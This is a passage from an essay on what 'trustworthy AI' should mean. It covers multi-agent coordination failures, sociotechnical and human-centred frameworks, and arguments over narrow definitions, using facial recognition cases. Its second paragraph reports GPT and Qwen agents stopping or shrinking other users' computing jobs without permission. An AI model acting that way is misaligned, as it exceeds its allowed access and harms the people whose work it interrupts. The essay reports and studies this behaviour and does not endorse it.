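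The teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever did fell from 82% to 25% as teams grew from four to sixteen. In the group bookings, someone almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message often arrived after that agent had committed. At the clinic, Claude Opus 5 agents tended to book an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the runs that allowed a comparison, they succeeded 81.0% of the time when they could not message one another and 69.5% when they could.

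A group's score can also rise when one member is harmed. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The researchers had assigned each job a value based on the deadlines and consequences its owner described. In a real laboratory, people would argue about those values, and a higher group score would not console someone whose job an agent had stopped.

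Separate agents do not have to do worse than a single agent. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's Opus 5 agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, the team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's. Adding a team lead helped with the computing budget but made almost no difference to group bookings, where blocking the final order until the agent had read its messages worked better. All these fixes require somebody with authority over the shared resource, and there may be no such person when strangers' agents meet in a booking system.

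Agents can also get in one another's way simply because they think alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents chose between option A, which could complete six jobs, and option B, which could complete two. In all 24 runs where they shared a record of an earlier success, every agent chose A, so the group completed six jobs when eight were possible. The researchers also tried giving each agent a private random number and sending those with numbers below 0.22 to B. If nine agents with one job each followed this rule, and those with higher numbers chose A, they would complete about 7.4 jobs on average without communicating.

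People may avoid some of this crowding because they differ from one another. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents and people received the same kind of traffic warning. The agents kept avoiding one road, which left it less crowded. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes per journey, but no agent did. Two other families of models had a weaker tendency to avoid the road. A vendor that tested a single agent would see a sensible response to a warning, and would find the problem only by testing many agents together.

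### Attempts to widen the definition

Mehrotra and colleagues want work on trustworthy AI to combine technical rigour with attention to society and institutions. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, starts from eight older rules for designing a technology together with the work around it. He and his colleagues drew these rules from 17 papers and checked them against 306 problems from 13 cases, in fields such as healthcare and manufacturing. Only one case involved AI, so Herrmann revised the rules using 18 papers on human-centred AI. In his version, colleagues help to explain what an AI system does, staff can choose when to use it, and people affected by its results can influence or even veto them. He also notes that the newer guidelines can conflict. Under some, a system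 should give accurate answers, while under others it should offer several different answers and let the user choose.

Multi-level versions of human-centred AI, such as Shneiderman's fifteen recommendations, also cover the organisation, the industry and the government. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, by Wei Xu, says the success of AI should depend partly on whether it protects human dignity and benefits society. Xu treats a person and an AI system as one joint system, in which the person leads and has final authority. Shneiderman would still object to calling the computer a collaborator.

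In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer return to the psychological model that divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. They combine these with fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in a grid of twelve sets of questions. For a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages, one question is whether the system looks for mitigating circumstances behind an applicant's missed payments. They apply the questions to the AI and the bank together, which partly avoids the objection that a machine cannot have goodwill.

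Different people can reach different answers with the scorecard. If the bank's system favours married applicants, a married couple who disapprove could rate it high on benevolence toward them but low on integrity. Singh and Mayer also point out that the people a system is meant to catch may trust it less the more able it is. This describes Glukhin's position better than any measure of accuracy does. Their suggestion to add up the answers is less helpful, because a high score for ability could offset a low one for benevolence.

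Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025), in *(Re) Conceptualizing trustworthy AI*, reviewed research on trust and concluded that trustworthiness depends partly on the user's perception. A person's judgement of whether to trust an AI system's output may change with time pressure or the stakes, even if the developer has met every standard. This is useful for designers to know, since a weather forecaster with two minutes to issue a storm warning may treat a model's output differently from one with an hour. But perceived trustworthiness cannot replace actual trustworthiness, since the skin-cancer classifier did worse on the doctor's patients with dark skin even though she trusted it.

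In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) treat trust as a moral relationship that people build over time, and reject the idea that trustworthiness is a property a system can have. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are persons through their relationships with others. On this view, people who have suffered surveillance or discrimination may be right to distrust a system that meets every official requirement. Amugongo and colleagues also warn of "ethics washing", in which an organisation adopts principles to look good without changing how it uses its power.

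The people affected by an AI system can take part in each stage of its development. For software that advises doctors on antibiotics, patients, doctors and pharmacists would together choose the aim, such as reducing unnecessary prescriptions without delaying treatment. They would also help to choose the data and define success, and a committee representing them would review the system after release. The weakness of this approach is that communities disagree. A sick patient may want an antibiotic immediately, while everyone else benefits if doctors prescribe fewer, because bacteria then develop resistance more slowly. Participants can discuss this conflict in a workshop, but someone still has to decide how to resolve it.

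The table applies each approach to the ranking program.

| Approach | What the vendor's team would do differently | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Herrmann's sociotechnical rules | Redesign recruiters' work along with the program, and let applicants challenge a ranking | Checks of the original rules against past problems, mostly without AI |
| Multi-level human-centred AI | Seek changes in company policy, industry standards and law as well as in the software | Good for some practices, such as testing, and weak for many others |
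| Singh and Mayer's scorecard | Answer the twelve sets of questions from the applicant's position as well as the employer's | A worked example about a bank, with no trial |
| Wirz and colleagues' account | Study how recruiters judge the rankings when they are short of time | A review of earlier research |
| Amugongo and colleagues' moral relationship | Agree the program's aim and tests with applicants' representatives, and keep meeting them after release | Illustrative scenarios in healthcare and education |

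None of this evidence compares systems built under one of these approaches with similar systems built without it. Any of the five might make the vendor notice the rejected applicants. Most would do little about aggregate harm, because they examine one system and the people around it. A song generator's developer could consult musicians for a year and still not know how many tracks its competitors' customers would upload. The multi-level approach is better suited to this problem because an industry body or a government can count uploads across all companies.

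### The case for a narrow definition

An engineer can take all these harms seriously and still want to keep them out of the definition of trustworthy AI. *The epistemologies of trust*, a paper based on discussions at George Washington University, attributes the disagreement to different worldviews. People who see trust as something to measure ask how well the camera works, while people who think about power ask who controls it. A narrow definition covers only the first question and leaves the second to others, for four reasons.

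Other people can test a narrow claim and show whether it is false. If the hospital says its agent causes a tenfold overdose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 orders, pharmacists can count the overdoses. A claim that the agent benefits society is much harder to disprove, because people disagree about what counts as a benefit and how long to wait for it. A company therefore risks little by making the broad claim. This helps explain how the term "trustworthy AI" came to mean less as it spread, which was Stix's complaint.

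A narrow definition also avoids promising things that engineers cannot deliver. The vendor's engineers can make the ranking program treat identical job applications the same way, but they cannot stop an employer from using it to replace half its recruiters, or control how many other employers buy it. Similarly, nobody expects a structural engineer who certifies that a bridge will carry a given load to also certify that the town needed the bridge.

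Whether a town needs a bridge, whether 173 arrests justify scanning 470,000 people, and which definition of fairness to use are all political questions. Voters can remove politicians who answer them badly, but not a camera company's engineers. The EU's AI Act forbids most live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people. Lawmakers reached that compromise in public after years of argument. If trustworthiness included benefit to society, the company selling the cameras might be the first to judge whether they benefit society.

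Finally, many harmful AI systems do not work. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that people who study or regulate AI often debate its ethics without first asking whether a product does what its seller claims. For example, researchers reported in 2021 that a sepsis alarm sold by the company Epic had missed 67% of the patients with sepsis at a Michigan hospital, while going off for 18% of all patients. A hospital could have found this problem by having the alarm independently tested before buying it, without needing a theory of social benefit. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) adds that some failures may appear only in real use, and that misleading advertising could make the harm worse.

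A narrow question can even be the most effective criticism of a controversial system. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police on London's railways spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. The system made only one false match, an excellent result by that measure, but it led directly to no arrests. Someone with no objection to surveillance could still ask what the public got for its money. The system's defenders would have to answer that question even if they argued that it deterred criminals or that few wanted people happened to pass.

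Raji and colleagues describe making sure that a system works properly as a "necessary first step" toward protecting people. Their argument is a good reason to test first whether a system works, but it does not imply that a system is acceptable if it passes.

### What a narrow label can seem to approve

The word "trustworthy" is praise. If an engineer certifies Moscow's facial recognition cameras as trustworthy, meaning only that they match faces accurately, the certificate may be correct by her definition. But a police chief could still show it to the public as evidence that they have nothing to fear.

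The response to the London court case shows how people can give a limited finding a wider meaning. The judges said they were not assessing the merits of face recognition as a policing tool. They refused to admit expert reports on its reach and effectiveness because these did not bear on whether the policy was lawful. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate either, and Page (2026) writes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Yet Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes a reaction calling the judgment "a significant and important victory for public safety". Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

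A court judgment differs from an engineering certificate, and one enthusiastic quotation does not show how often people misread either. Defenders of the narrow definition could also simply choose a narrower word than "trustworthy". A certificate for "one false match in 500,000 faces, in these stations and this light" would be difficult to mistake for approval of surveillance. This would solve much of the problem, though companies that have spent years advertising trustworthy AI would probably resist the change.

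It would not solve the problem of political institutions that fail to act. Dividing the work between engineers and politicians is reasonable only if politicians do their part. In Moscow the state itself was using the cameras against a peaceful protester. London has courts and elections, but its police expanded their use of face recognition while campaigners were still asking Parliament for a law.

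Engineers could help without deciding what is good for society. Besides the error rate, the vendor of a camera system could publish how many people it scans, what happens to those it does not match, who pays for it, and whom the buyer consulted. Outsiders could check these facts, and a court or parliament could use them. Publishing them would not have helped Glukhin, because the people with the power to stop the cameras wanted the cameras in use. In a case like his, an engineer could offer protection only by refusing to build or sell the system.
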